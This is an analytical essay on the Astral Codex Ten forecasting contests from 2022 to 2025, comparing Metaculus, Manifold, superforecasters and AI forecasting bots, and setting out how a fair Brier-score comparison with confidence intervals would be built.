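Alexander had also hoped to test Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, because he believed it usually did worse than Metaculus. But in January 2025 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that "we never got around to making it work". He probably meant the 2025 contest, which was just opening, but there is no Polymarket comparison for 2024 either. There was little evidence for his belief. Firstsigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* graded forecasts of the 2022 US midterm elections and found that Metaculus came first, Manifold was near the average and Polymarket was below it. By firstsigma's very rough estimate,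 similar results would have to occur 10 to 50 times to be statistically significant.

### A projection from the middle of 2024

The one partial comparison for 2024 is the mid-year projection by Entropic Thoughts, in which the community's January forecasts (0.167) came out slightly ahead of Zvi's blind ones (0.183). It relied on treating the mid-year community prediction as the true probability of each event. If that probability is q and someone's January forecast was f, the expected squared error is:

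q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = q(1 − q) + (f − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is the same for everyone, so all the differences between forecasters come from (f − q)², the squared distance between a January forecast and the community's mid-year one. This favours the January community, because its forecast and the mid-year one drew on many of the same people, and probably on some of the same unrevised forecasts.

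Suppose the community gave an event a 30% chance in both January and July, and one forecaster gave it 10% in January. The method scores the community at 0.21 and the forecaster at 0.25. If the true probability was 10%, their expected scores should have been 0.13 and 0.09, so the method wrongly ranks the community ahead of the forecaster.

The projection still has some value, because the community had six more months of news by then, and January forecasts far from its new position were often wrong. But the gap of 0.016 between the community and Zvi is small. Entropic Thoughts' final score was about 0.034 worse than projected, roughly twice that gap.

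Metaculus also publishes scores for the community prediction on each question. On RyanBeck's Codeforces question, for example, the community prediction had a peer score of 41.5. These scores normally average over the whole time a question is open, so they include months of updates and don't measure how good the forecasts were in January.

### What happened in 2022 and 2023

The earlier contests provide much better evidence, though not about 2024. The table shows the percentage of entrants that each method outscored.

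| Method | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84 | 70 |
| Average of all participants | 84 | 95 |
| Average of superforecasters | 97 | between 95 and 98 |
| Prediction markets | 99.5 | 89 (Manifold) |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | – | 98 |
| Metaculus | – | 99.5 |

For 2022, the organisers found market prices for 61 of the 71 questions. On those 61, according to Astral Codex Ten (2023), the average of everyone's forecasts did as well as the median superforecaster. Eric Neyman's more elaborate way of combining the forecasts gained one percentile. Choosing the forecasters made more difference, since the average of 12 superforecasters beat 97% of entrants.

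The markets beat 506 of the 508 entrants, but their traders could research without a time limit, while contestants had five minutes per question. Sam Marks and Neyman replied that the markets had a handicap too, because most were new Manifold markets with fewer than ten traders each. Marks and Neyman thought the markets had done well because only people who knew something about a question bet on it, whereas the contest encouraged everyone to answer everything. Alexander wrote that, if so, larger markets might "totally blow away" the other participants in 2023.

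Manifold's 2023 markets had about 150 traders on average, and Astral Codex Ten reported that the markets did worse than the plain average of all participants' forecasts. The creator of the market on the 2024 contest replied that Manifold had been much smaller at the start of 2023 and had probably become more accurate since, through growth and other improvements.

Crowd size can't be the whole explanation, because Alexander also found that the median forecast of 150 randomly chosen participants beat Manifold. With equal numbers of people, trading seemed to make the forecasts less accurate. This surprised him enough that he suggested someone double-check it. The traders who set the 18% price evidently didn't expect growth to close the gap with Metaculus.

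Samotsvety's result has other weaknesses. The forecasts were not really a team effort, because one member made them and showed them to the rest, who raised no objection. For legal reasons the team could not enter the contest properly and sent its forecasts later, so Alexander had to trust that they dated from January.

Metaculus had the best result of any method, and it had also scored better than Manifold in an earlier comparison. On 64 questions that appeared on both sites, *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* found mean Brier scores of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, where lower is better. The questions were not a random sample, and they had started on Metaculus, which may have favored its forecasters.

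The 2023 contest avoided that problem, but its timing was uneven. Blind Mode closed in January and Full Mode in February, and Alexander used a figure for the markets somewhere between their January and February scores. The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts therefore probably reflected newer information than Blind Mode entrants had. This doesn't explain why Metaculus beat Manifold, which had the same advantage.

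Alexander said the Metaculus forecast gave more weight to people with good past records. Metaculus's ordinary community prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the 99.5th percentile may not apply to the figure Metaculus displayed on the 2024 questions.

Ezra Karger, one of the few individuals to outscore Metaculus in 2023, also relied largely on combining other people's forecasts. He compared Manifold's prices with the forecasts of superforecasters who had put the chances of the S&P 500 and Bitcoin rising in 2023 between 30% and 80%, which he considered the only reasonable range. He then changed the numbers where he strongly disagreed, by more than 15 percentage points on six questions. The overall winner, Douglas Campbell, said he "mostly didn't research anything too much" and had consulted Metaculus on a few questions.

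In both years, the average forecast of a small group of good forecasters beat both the group's typical member and the whole crowd's average. Markets fell from first place in the first year to below the crowd's average in the second. Alexander gave no margins of error in either year, and a few surprises can change a ranking based on 50 or 60 questions. In 2023, for example, most forecasters were badly wrong about whether Bitcoin would end the year above $30,000.

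### Why 2024 could not repeat the test

In 2023, most contestants submitted their answers through Alexander's form, and Metaculus was a separate group to compare them with. In 2024, the contestants were Metaculus forecasters themselves. Comparing the participants' average with the community prediction would mostly have compared two ways of combining the same people's forecasts, so it couldn't show whether Metaculus users forecast better than ACX readers. The contest rules also don't mention any way of identifying superforecasters among the entrants.

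Manifold was a separate site, but entrants could see its prices before the January snapshot. Zvi adjusted his entries in response to those prices, and asked anyone comparing him with other forecasters to use the adjusted numbers, not his blind ones. Most entrants left no record of a blind forecast, so nobody can remove Manifold's influence from their entries.

That influence could have helped Metaculus beat Manifold. Suppose a contestant's own forecasts are typically 20 points from the true probabilities and Manifold's are 15 points off, with unrelated errors. If the contestant enters the midpoint of the two each time, the typical error falls to √(20² + 15²) / 2, or 12.5 points. The contestant then beats Manifold, despite being less accurate alone, because some of the errors cancel out.

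Metaculus had less influence on Manifold than the reverse, because it hid its community prediction until after the snapshot, so Manifold's traders could not copy it.

Many forecasters do worse than the market price even when they can see it. *The copier line* examines ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with human forecasters and shows them market prices on some questions. Of its 527 forecasters, 442 (84%) scored worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. A high score in such a test may show only that a forecaster knew to stay close to the price.

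### What a fair comparison would take

Someone with the 2024 snapshot and Manifold's price history could still make a useful, though not independent, comparison. It would have to use the same questions for every method, because Brier scores depend heavily on difficulty. In 2025, Entropic Thoughts scored 0.21 in the ACX contest and 0.12 in one run by Vox, while the community scored 0.17 and about 0.07. Both scored better in the Vox contest because its questions were easier. If Manifold had no market on a question, or someone skipped it, the comparison should leave it out for everyone, as the organisers did with ten questions in 2022.

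The forecasts should also come from the same moment. For 2024, that means using Manifold's price and the community prediction from 11:59 pm Pacific time on 21 January. Using Metaculus' spot scoring time of 1 February would give the community eleven extra days of news. Timing is a bigger problem with AI systems, because people often test them on events that have already happened, and news of the outcome may have leaked into the system's training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' research, cites this risk as a reason to doubt several claims of superhuman accuracy.

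The choice of score also affects the comparison, and analysts should make it before seeing the results. In 2022, liberals had better average raw scores than conservatives, and older people had better ones than younger people. Neyman argued for using percentile ranks instead because a few terrible scores had skewed the averages. Both differences disappeared when he used percentile ranks.

With those choices made, the analyst subtracts one method's squared error from the other's on each question and averages the differences. A hard question raises both errors, so much of the effect of difficulty drops out. The spread of the differences then shows how far luck could have moved the average:

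approximate 95% interval = average difference ± 2 × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. For two methods that typically differ by ten percentage points on questions near 50%, s is about 0.1, and the margin over 36 questions is 0.033, the same as under MacKay's rule.

If the final results had shown the same gap of 0.016 that Entropic Thoughts projected between the community and Zvi, the interval would run from −0.017 to +0.049, so either could have been the better forecaster. It would take about 160 questions to make a gap that small convincing, and more if the questions were related, as several of the economic ones were. A complete table for 2024 would probably establish only large differences.

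### Bots and professionals

The 2025 contest admitted bots, which are programs that use AI models to research questions and enter forecasts. Astral Codex Ten reported that GreeneiBot2 came 9th out of 2,975 participants and that metac-o1+asknews, Metaculus' own bot built on OpenAI's o1 model and a news service, came 11th. Luck is a less likely explanation because both bots also did well in Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, a tournament for bots. GreeneiBot2 came third there in the last quarter of 2024, and metac-o1 won the next round.

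The community prediction would have come second in that late-2024 tournament. It also did well in the 2025 ACX contest, where Entropic Thoughts' forecast was closer to the outcome than the community's on only 13 of 32 questions. Entropic Thoughts doesn't give the date of the community forecasts used in this comparison, so they may have benefited from later news.

Metaculus followed most of the procedure above in its spring 2026 comparison of bots and people. Ten professional forecasters, chosen from the site's best, answered 99 of the bots' questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on those 99. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two teams question by question.

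The bots averaged −1.25 points against the professionals (95% interval −4.87 to +2.37), where zero means equal accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, that is like the bots giving the actual outcome 79% when the professionals gave it 80%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' score had been −20.03, which is like giving 65% instead of 80%. The professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Metaculus warned against calling the result a tie, since 99 questions were too few to show that the teams were equal.

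The gap was even smaller in the following round, for which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26, far too close to zero to show which team was better. Individually, professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in spring. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion, though on a benchmark where market prices help both sides.

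Averaging helps most when the forecasters are good to begin with. In Metaculus' spring experiment, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Teams much larger than ten did worse. In summer, the average of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the top ten's −0.26. Metaculus could pick out the better bots in advance because it had their scores on other questions. The ACX contests had shown the same pattern with people in 2022 and 2023, when the superforecasters' average beat that of a much larger crowd.
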